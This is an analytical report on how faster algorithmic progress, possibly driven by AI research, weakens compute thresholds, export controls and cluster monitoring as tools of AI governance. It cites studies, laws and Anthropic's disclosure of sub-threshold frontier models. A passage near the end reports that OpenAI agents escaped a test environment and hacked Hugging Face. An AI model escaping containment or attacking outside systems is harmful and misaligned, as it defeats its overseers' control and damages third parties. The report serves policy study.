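# How governance leverage changes if software rather than hardware drives AI acceleration

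## What does control of AI chips give a government?

Compute governance means steering AI development through rules on who may buy AI chips, who must report using them, and what may run on them. Governments adopted it because the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that officials can count, trace and withhold. But AI also improves when developers find better methods and apply them on chips they already have, and developers increasingly use AI systems to find those methods. If most progress came that way, rules on chips might become much less effective. The size of that effect would depend on what the chips do and the point at which each rule applies.

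### What compute is and where it goes

*Compute* is the computing power used for AI. The amount used for a single piece of work, such as training one model, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP (a one with 25 zeros). An Nvidia H800, a data-centre chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that real training runs achieve 15 to 35 percent of that. At those rates, one chip would need about 900 to 2,100 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten thousand chips would need one to two and a half months. Compute governance starts from the fact that training a leading model takes far more than a few machines.

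Developers use compute in three ways. *Training compute* is used for the long run in which a model learns from data. *Experiment compute* is used to test ideas before and between those runs, for example by training ten small models on ten mixtures of text to see which mixture works best. *Inference compute* is used to run a finished model, whether a person is asking a chatbot to shorten an email or an AI company is using its own model to write code or plan experiments. This internal use is growing very fast at OpenAI. According to *Data Insights*, a running list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay.

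The final training run for a released model uses a small part of a company's research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to these final runs. The rest went to experiments, basic research, unreleased models and generating artificial training data. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs made up roughly 23 percent of compute spending on research and development at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai. The final runs' share of computing operations is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a big run does.

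Serving customers also takes a large share of compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. If the 2024 proportions still held within the research half, final training runs used about a twentieth of the company's compute, and a rule based only on the size of the final run would account for only that share.

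### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and people to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these for a government to control, because it has four properties that the others mostly lack.

Large clusters of AI chips are *detectable*. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building needs permits, a grid connection and a lot of land. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Satellites can find most such buildings but cannot show what the machines inside are doing. Most large data centres also host ordinary computing, so a government still needs the operator to tell it what the machines are being used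 for.

Compute is also *excludable*. Two users cannot have the same chip at the same moment, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off, if necessary by unplugging the network. But once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it for free. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

Compute is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nobody has a comparable measure for a research team's talent.

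Finally, the *supply chain is concentrated*. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Chip design looked almost as concentrated. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 percent, but leaves out the chips that Google designs for itself. That omission matters more now because shipments of Google's chips through its partner Broadcom reached the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A government that tried to govern AI through Nvidia alone would therefore miss many AI chips.

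Sastry and colleagues scored each input, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The scores are expert judgements rather than measurements. The "low" score for excluding people from algorithms needs qualifying, because a company can keep a method secret until it is published or leaked, and the leading developers publish much less than they once did. Some control over algorithms is therefore possible, but for now companies hold it rather than the state.

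### What governments do with the control

Most industries face rules on how people use a product. Sastry and colleagues thought rules on use would fall short for the most dangerous AI systems, because a single copy of a model runs on few chips and a regulator could never find every copy. Thieves could also run a stolen model where no regulator has authority. They therefore focused on the development of AI, and on chips, the input to development that is easiest to track. Controlling chips gives a government three powers: visibility, allocation and enforcement.

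*Visibility* is knowing who is developing which AI systems. Chip counts give a rough ranking of who could build the most capable systems, and usage records can add detail without anyone reading a customer's data. For example, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that a cluster serving customers has constant internet traffic, while a cluster training a model mostly reads data from local storage.

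*Allocation* is influence over who gets to develop AI, and how fast. The American and British governments give university researchers access to publicly funded computers, while export bans restrict access to chips. Heim and colleagues also raise the idea of a state reserve of chips that a government could release or hold back to change the overall pace of development.

*Enforcement* is the ability to stop somebody who breaks the rules. A cloud company can already do this by shutting a customer out. More ambitious proposals would build the rules into the hardware. One is to make chips that can connect at high speed to only a few others, which nobody had done when Heim and colleagues wrote. Another is to require cryptographic signatures from several parties before a large training run can start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

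Two of the instruments governments have relied on are compute thresholds and export controls. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. *Export controls* restrict sales abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has limited Chinese buyers' access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, under rules it has since revised.

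The third instrument is *monitoring of large clusters and cloud services*. Owners of large clusters report each cluster's location and computing power, and cloud companies check who their largest customers are. A US executive order of October 2023 set up duties of this kind, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Cloud companies are a convenient place to monitor AI developers because OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, rent nearly all their hardware.

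All this depends heavily on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European, American and British arrangements and found that all of them rely on compute figures from the developers themselves. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or to find a training run that a developer had left out.

### Three ways for AI to speed up its own progress

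Chips are only one source of better AI. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and it rises with better methods and better data. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, measured relative to a base year. If a company doubles its chips and finds methods that are three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold, but a customs officer would see only the increase in chips.

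Either factor could grow faster once AI systems do much of the research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) separates three feedback loops with very different physical requirements. In each loop, better AI helps produce better AI, whether through software, chip technology (better chips) or chip production (more chips).

The software loop needs the least, because it runs on chips the developer already has. A researcher, human or AI, thinks of a change to the training method, tests it on small models, and puts it into the next large run if it works. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take a month or more on ten thousand H800s, but three to eight days on a hundred thousand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Larger runs take longer, but some changes, such as a more efficient way of running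 a finished model, need no new training run at all. One turn of the loop can therefore take days or months. The loop also needs compute for experiments, and researchers disagree about how much this slows it down.

In the chip-technology loop, AI systems help design a better chip. Engineers then have to simulate and check the design, make the stencils of its pattern, and print that pattern on silicon wafers through hundreds of steps. They must also cut, test and package the chips before they can go into servers. Design alone takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to IAPS. Google's second, third and fourth generations of AI chip went into service 27, 15 and 15 months after their predecessors.

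Those intervals apply when designers can use a manufacturing process that exists or is nearly ready. A new process takes far longer. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that developing a process, building the capacity for it and ramping up production now takes five to seven years. By that estimate, a process that an AI system invented in December 2026 would reach high-volume production between late 2031 and late 2033.

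In the chip-production loop, AI systems, or the money they earn, help to build more chip factories, known as fabs. Wei said, in remarks that SemiWiki transcribed, that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach volume production. TSMC's second fab in Japan, for example, should start commercial production in 2028, Focus Taiwan reported.

Wei was answering questions about a would-be competitor, Elon Musk's TeraFab project, and had every reason to stress how hard the business is. Other figures suggest that organisation accounts for part of the delay. Semiconductor Digest reported estimates from the fab builder Exyte that getting from permits to first wafers takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, against about 20 for one very large fab in Taiwan. Better planning and faster permits, perhaps with help from AI, could evidently save a year or more, but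 they would not cut construction time to the days or months that a software change takes.

The supply of AI chips can grow quickly despite long lead times. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is very fast for heavy industry. That growth comes largely from designs and factories that companies committed to years earlier, along with shorter-term measures such as TSMC's conversion of older production lines. Unlike software, however, hardware cannot respond quickly to a new discovery.

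*Hardware-led acceleration* is faster progress that comes mainly from more or better chips. It depends on fabs, shipments and new data centres, so officials have years to notice it and places to intervene. *Software-led acceleration* is faster progress that comes mainly from better algorithms, data and training methods on roughly the same chips, and it can happen entirely inside buildings that the authorities have already counted. *Governance leverage* is how much a rule changes the pace or direction of AI development, given what a government can observe and enforce. Compute thresholds, export controls and inspections each get their leverage from a different point in the physical chain. If software drives most of the progress, what does a threshold cover when a smaller training run gives the same capability? How does an export control limit a developer that already has enough chips to keep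 improving? And what can an inspector learn from a cluster whose size and power draw stay the same while its models improve?

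## How do better algorithms weaken compute controls?

Governments set a compute limit based on what they expect a model trained with that much compute to be able to do. Better algorithms make such a model more capable, so if nobody updates the limit, developers can train increasingly capable models without exceeding it.

### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid, takes C₀ operations with today's methods. Suppose too that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year. The same ability then takes C₀/a operations next year, C₀/a² the year after, and C₀/aᵗ after *t* years. If a government bans or licenses training runs above L operations, the ability drops below the limit after

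t = ln(C₀/L) / ln(a) years.

Suppose an ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times lower. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the ability will fit within the limit after ln(100)/ln(3), or 4.2, years. This would take 2 years if efficiency improved tenfold a year, and 1.1 years if it improved sixtyfold. These rates are illustrative, but they span the estimates of past progress cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which range from 3 to 60 times a year.

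The same fall looks more dramatic when counted in chips. Assume a chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40 percent of an H100's peak and a good rate for a real training run. It then performs about 3.5×10²¹ operations in 100 days, so finishing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes about 29,000 chips, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 290. The table also shows how much longer the limit would last if the government set it ten times lower, and how long it would be before a single chip could do the whole training run in 100 days.

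| Efficiency gain per year | Time until 290 chips are enough | Extra time from a limit ten times lower | Time until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 9.4 years |
| 10× | 2 years | 1 year | 4.5 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 7 months | 2.5 years |

Officials would have a decent chance of finding a cluster of 29,000 chips, which would draw about 35 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that only about 500 data centres in the world exceed 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to work through. A cluster of 290 chips would draw about 350 kilowatts, as much as about 320 American homes, and could sit in an ordinary commercial building. Scher and Thiergart think a state that had 5,000 chips, about seventeen times as many, could probably hide them. The smaller cluster would also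 get easier to hide, because chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. After 4.2 years of that improvement, new chips could do the same work on only about 50 kilowatts.

A developer with a large, fully registered cluster also benefits. If better algorithms reduce a training run to 10²⁴ FLOP, it takes one day on 29,000 chips instead of 100 days, so it could fit between two legitimate jobs.

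Barnett argues that a government that wants to stop such a model from being trained anywhere has to keep lowering the threshold on the clusters it already monitors. It also has to start monitoring smaller clusters, which are far more numerous and belong to far more people. Each of these steps catches more harmless work. Ansari cites a warning that a threshold low enough to block dangerous miniature systems would disrupt a lot of academic and business computing. Barnett expects that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible by the time one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

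That end point may be further away than the last column of the table implies. The formula treats *a* as a constant, which assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important advance of the past decade, the transformer design behind today's language models, saved a larger proportion at larger scales. The LSTM, the design it replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extrapolation, the gap was about 77 times at the scale of leading models in 2017. Most of the smaller improvements the paper tested each cut compute by less than a factor of two.

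If future advances follow the transformer's pattern, each one will save less as the required training run gets smaller, and the last steps, from a few hundred chips to one, will be slow. The evidence is only suggestive, because the largest models in these experiments had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a tiny fraction of what leading models have. It is still a good reason to trust the formula more for the fall from 29,000 chips to 290 than for the fall to a single chip.

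### How much a freeze on compute would slow progress

A government might respond by targeting the pace of AI development instead of one ability. It could stop compute from growing by banning new chip sales or capping training runs. Effective compute would still grow, but only through better algorithms.

If, without a freeze, compute grows fourfold each year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the total. Compute's share is ln(4)/(ln(4) + ln(3)), or 1.386/2.485, which is 56 percent. Freezing compute removes that share and leaves effective compute tripling every year.

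If AI systems took over most of the research, efficiency might grow thirtyfold a year. A freeze on compute would then remove only 29 percent of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. Effective compute would still grow thirtyfold a year, much faster than the twelvefold growth that originally worried the government. The break-even point is twelvefold efficiency growth a year, at which a freeze only returns progress to its old speed.

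| Efficiency gain per year | Growth of effective compute if compute grows 4× a year | Growth with compute frozen | Share of logarithmic growth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12× a year | 3× a year | 56% |
| 12× | 48× a year | 12× a year | 36% |
| 30× | 120× a year | 30× a year | 29% |

Suppose an alarming milestone requires a thousandfold increase in effective compute. If efficiency triples each year, developers would reach it in 2.8 years without the freeze and 6.3 years with it, a delay of three and a half years. If efficiency grows thirtyfold each year, they would take 1.4 years without the freeze and 2.0 years with it. The same policy, at the same cost to the chip industry and its customers, would then delay them by about seven months.

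All these rates are also illustrative. The fourfold figure is close to some recent trends. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, an index of its publications, lists Anthropic's compute spending as growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's as growing threefold. Total AI compute capacity grew more slowly, by 2.6 times in a year. If a developer's compute grew at only that rate, a freeze would remove 47 percent rather than 56 percent of the growth in the threefold case. The thirtyfold figure represents a hypothetical case of software-led acceleration.

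The accounting also treats compute and efficiency as independent, which they probably are not. If some methods help mainly in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then developers stuck at one size would miss part of the efficiency gain. A freeze might also slow research on algorithms; *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as limited by experiment compute alone. Both effects would make a freeze more powerful than the table implies. But a ban on chip sales would not immediately freeze training compute. If final training runs use about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute, the company could make its largest run several times bigger by moving existing chips from other work.

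### Why the developers with the most chips stay ahead

Many supporters of compute governance accept that better algorithms weaken compute limits, but they think this account leaves out the gains to large developers. A method that lets a small developer do more with 290 chips usually also lets a large one do more with 290,000.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use a simple model in which a developer's investment buys a certain number of operations, and its algorithms turn those operations into performance. Cheaper hardware increases the number of operations each dollar buys, and better algorithms increase the performance those operations produce. Both lower the investment needed for any given performance, so more developers can reach it, which the paper calls the *access effect*. Both also raise the performance that any given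 investment can buy, which it calls the *performance effect*.

Both effects appear when three developers of different sizes adopt the same new methods. Suppose a leading company can afford training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, a mid-sized firm 10²⁴ and a university laboratory 10²². Some new ability needs 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, so nobody has it yet. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and budgets stay fixed, the company gets the ability after one year, the firm after three and the laboratory after five. But by the time the firm gets it, the company can do with 10²⁶ FLOP what would take 10²⁹ with today's methods. The ability has spread, but the company still has 100 times the firm's effective compute, as it did at the start.

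In practice, the gap between leading developers and others may widen. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers raise their spending much faster than others do. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leaders also publish less than they used to, so smaller developers may get new methods late or not at all. Gundlach and colleagues describe methods that save more computing in larger runs, which favour developers who can afford those runs.

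From this, Pilz and colleagues concluded that the biggest spenders will usually be the first to encounter a dangerous new ability, so supervising a handful of companies can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time". Some specialised systems are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of GPT-3's total, and similar biological tools could help somebody design a weapon. A threshold aimed at the largest general-purpose models would be far too high to cover AlphaFold.

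*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) defends compute thresholds against the objection that better algorithms will make them pointless. The paper proposes rules for chips with a tamper-resistant second processor, which could prove what a chip had been used for or stop it from breaking a rule. Such a system could take years to build, so it would be a poor investment if better algorithms soon made it useless. Aarne and Petrie argue that better algorithms also improve the largest models, and that developers with more compute will very likely keep their advantage and can use their stronger models to protect everyone else from weaker ones. An international agreement would therefore only need to govern "the ever-moving frontier", with thresholds that countries renegotiate as the technology changes, and would not have to hold back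 any particular ability forever.

### When that reply works and when it fails

Whether this answer is good depends on the government's goal. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes *frontier targets*, which concern the most capable systems at any given time, from *fixed-capability targets*, which concern a specific ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox.

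The reply is largely right when governments are concerned with frontier models. A government may want the most capable new models tested before release, or to know which companies could build them next year. The developers it cares about will probably still be those with the largest clusters, even as everyone's algorithms improve. Toner is sceptical of chip controls as a defence against terrorists, but thinks they are a much more realistic way to limit how many players can build the enormous clusters that frontier training requires.

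Software-led acceleration makes the performance effect less reliable, because in its simple form the effect assumes that everyone gets new methods at about the same time. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute could match the leader if its own secret methods were a hundred times as efficient. When efficiency triples each year, a hundredfold advantage amounts to 4.2 years of progress, a lead nobody is likely to keep. When efficiency grows sixtyfold a year, the same advantage amounts to only 1.1 years. A small team with methods a year ahead could then come close to a rival with a hundred times its chips, and a regulator watching only the biggest clusters might miss it. However, Pilz and colleagues point out that the leaders in compute could run more and better AI researchers, which might let them find most of the new methods first.

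The reply fails when the goal is to keep a particular capability out of dangerous hands. A terrorist needs a model good enough to do the damage, even if others have better ones. Toner compares the falling compute requirement to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors have to worry about anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of it. In Toner's view, export controls are useless if the goal is to stop anyone from putting eight chips in a basement.

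The leaders' advantage does give everyone else some warning. Toner calls the time between the first appearance of an ability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*, during which defenders can patch software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile protective equipment. For abilities that spread because training takes less compute, the erosion formula also gives the length of this buffer. If the leader has R times as much compute as the attacker and both use the same methods, the attacker reaches the ability ln(R)/ln(a) years later. With a hundredfold difference in compute, the buffer is 4.2 years if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and 1.1 years if it improves sixtyfold. Faster algorithmic progress therefore shortens the buffer even though the leader's advantage in effective compute stays the same.

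The buffer is often shorter in practice, because attackers can download a model instead of training one. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar lag for a newer model from Z.ai. Such models don't always need a data centre to run. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months before, although it warned that small models may do better on tests than in real use. Defenders have to plan for these lags, but the lags don't measure the access effect, because they reflect companies' decisions to release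 their models as well as better algorithms.

Meanwhile, these abilities have become more serious. In April 2026, a model completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December both of those OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If open-weight models stay about half a year behind, people may be able to download a comparable model around mid-2027.

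Aarne and Petrie's hope that stronger models will protect against weaker ones is more plausible in some fields than others. A company with the best model can look for flaws in its customers' software before attackers with older models find them. In biology, as Pilz and colleagues warn, even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. Defenders also lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and extra compute no longer makes a meaningful difference. If some kinds of attack have a similar ceiling, everyone else will catch up with the leaders once they reach it.

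A long pause in AI development creates a different problem because it stops the performance effect. If the leading companies agree not to build anything more capable, better algorithms no longer advance the frontier, but they still bring it within reach of others. Someone with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could pass the agreed limit after 4.2 years if algorithmic efficiency grew threefold each year, or after 1.1 years if it grew sixtyfold. Barnett therefore thinks that a restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on AI research as well as on chips. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues instead for doing more to help society cope, since controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

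A government cannot easily use one compute threshold both to supervise the frontier and to contain a fixed danger. Suppose the largest training run today takes 10²⁶ FLOP and produces a model the government considers just barely dangerous. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, in two years the largest run will take 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP, but the dangerous ability will take only 1.1×10²⁵. A threshold meant to cover only the leaders should therefore rise by a factor of 16, while one meant to keep catching the dangerous ability has to fall by a factor of 9 and will also catch every run in between.

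## Do compute thresholds still catch the most capable models?

The legal thresholds now in force are fixed amounts of compute that lawmakers chose to identify the most capable models. Critics mostly worried that small developers would reach dangerous abilities with less compute than the thresholds. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its frontier models were also below the American threshold.

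### What the laws count

The European Union has the lower of the two main thresholds. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The total includes compute used to improve the model before release, such as for pretraining, generating artificial training data and *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset).

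American laws use a threshold ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on general-purpose models above 10²⁶ FLOP and on models of DNA or RNA above 10²³, as the policy analyst Dean Ball recounts in his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. That order is no longer in force, but in 2025 California wrote the 10²⁶ threshold into Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

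SB 53 has two tiers of developers. A *frontier developer* has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A *large frontier developer* also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, according to the definitions in the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act*. Large frontier developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers who meet only the compute test have to provide a much simpler transparency report, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

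The law firm Orrick notes in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that California's compute count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) and other material modifications, so a model can cross the threshold after release. But a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10²⁵ operations and lets anyone download it, and another company adds 2×10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. The result, at 1.1×10²⁶ operations, is a frontier model, but on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer.

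*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since enacted laws inspired by California's, with thresholds at or near 10²⁶ operations. The version New York's legislature first passed also included cost criteria. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it covered models that cost about $100 million to train, as well as some that cost as little as $5 million and were made by *distillation*, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's answers. Distillation is a way around a compute threshold because the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the operations.

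### Frontier models below 10²⁶

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company needs to train its Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to his statement as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so it covers roughly the training compute that California counts.

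When the White House set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, training GPT-4 had taken on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the next generation of models looked likely to cross the threshold. Three years later, some frontier models still haven't. If training compute for these models is at most ten times GPT-4's, it has grown by no more than about 2.2 times a year, much more slowly than Anthropic's compute spending, which has grown fourfold a year. Better methods made up for the smaller runs. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 2026 would be equivalent to a 2.7×10²⁷ FLOP run with 2023 methods, or 27 times the reporting threshold.

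McCandlish concluded that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than expected, that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that such gains could come faster as AI systems take over more of the research.

California's legislators foresaw part of this problem. In the findings at the start of SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation. That does not describe Anthropic, which is neither small nor behind the frontier. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, since one model above the compute threshold is enough, but the duties that apply to each frontier model do not cover its models below the threshold.

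Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders can't tell which ones fall below the legal threshold. "Most" means the largest may still be above it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the biggest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP and that several models in the smaller Opus series did not. Nesov had previously used prices and likely chip numbers to estimate about 3×10²⁶ for the first run of an Opus model, but lowered that estimate after the announcement. An informed outsider had wrongly placed a model above the threshold, which is a poor sign for regulators who hope to check companies' figures from public information.

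The disclosure deserves some trust because AI companies usually keep these numbers secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would help competitors. But it also makes Anthropic look good, since the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals do. None of those rivals has published comparable figures, so the American threshold may work better for other companies than it does for Anthropic.

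McCandlish also blamed the 10²⁶ line for leaving a serious incident outside the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But SB 53 also limits reporting to certain kinds of serious incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. If the attack was not one of those kinds, a lower compute line would not have made it reportable.

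### Gains made after training

Even an exact count of training compute would leave out what people do with a model after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the resulting improvements *non-model gains* and distinguishes three main types.

*Inference gain* comes from using more compute when a model runs. The model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A Qwen model with only four billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own draft answers. A company can train a model that small with a tiny fraction of 10²⁶ FLOP.

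*Systems gain* comes from what developers build around a model, such as tools, instructions and software that coordinates several copies. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for an espionage campaign. Developing such a system takes expertise and some inference compute, but once people know how to build it, that knowledge can spread freely. The builders may have no duties under these laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California and New York impose obligations only on the developers of models.

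*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something its developer never had, such as classified data on pathogens or a government's collection of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. If an asset had that effect, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP would perform like one trained with 10²⁶. But few organisations hold such assets, and because the assets are secret, the gain is almost impossible to measure in advance.

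A sceptic can reply that the underlying model still limits what non-model gains can achieve. Big Sleep and most of the other striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, so regulators would still be right to focus on models. Goemans and colleagues accept that models remain important, but argue that cheap improvements let more people do dangerous things even if the best systems still need the best models. Both points seem right. Non-model gains are a modest problem for a law that identifies the leading models for testing, but a much larger one for a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe, because somebody can improve such a model after the developer has finished counting its compute.

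The problem could grow if models start to learn continuously while people use them, since a model that was safe at release might change later. California's compute count would in principle include that extra training, but someone would have to keep tracking it, possibly across thousands of customers' separate copies.

### Is a rough filter good enough?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defence of compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that thresholds measure risk imperfectly and argue that they should only select models for closer examination. Training compute suits this purpose because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can in principle verify it. Heim and Koessler would base any restrictions on tests of the model itself.

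Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes a similar case, with more attention to cost. Tests for dangerous abilities are slow and expensive. Requiring them by law for every new model would lead to thousands of tests on models that nobody expects to be dangerous, and many start-ups couldn't afford to comply. Other ways of choosing which models to test, such as counting users, are less closely tied to capability and often can't be used until after release.

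Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which skills will appear at which scale. If so, there is no good reason to expect danger to begin at any particular amount of compute.

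Ball, who now works at OpenAI, also argued that a compute threshold gives AI companies another reason to reduce their compute use, which they already want to do because compute is a cost. American banking law similarly applies stricter rules to larger banks, but banks generally want to grow anyway. To show how quickly AI companies could reduce compute, Hyperdimensional cited a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one eighteenth as many parameters.

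Ball thought this left governments with two bad options. If they raised the threshold as frontier models used more compute, it would cover only the largest companies, which already tested their models, and smaller companies would soon match those models' abilities with less compute. If they kept it at 10²⁶, it would eventually cover much of the industry.

Anthropic's disclosure supports Ball on incentives but goes against the second prediction. Efficiency has improved so much that the 10²⁶ threshold does not cover most of one leading company's new models. The Hugging Face attack also makes it harder to argue that the largest companies need little outside supervision because they already take safety seriously.

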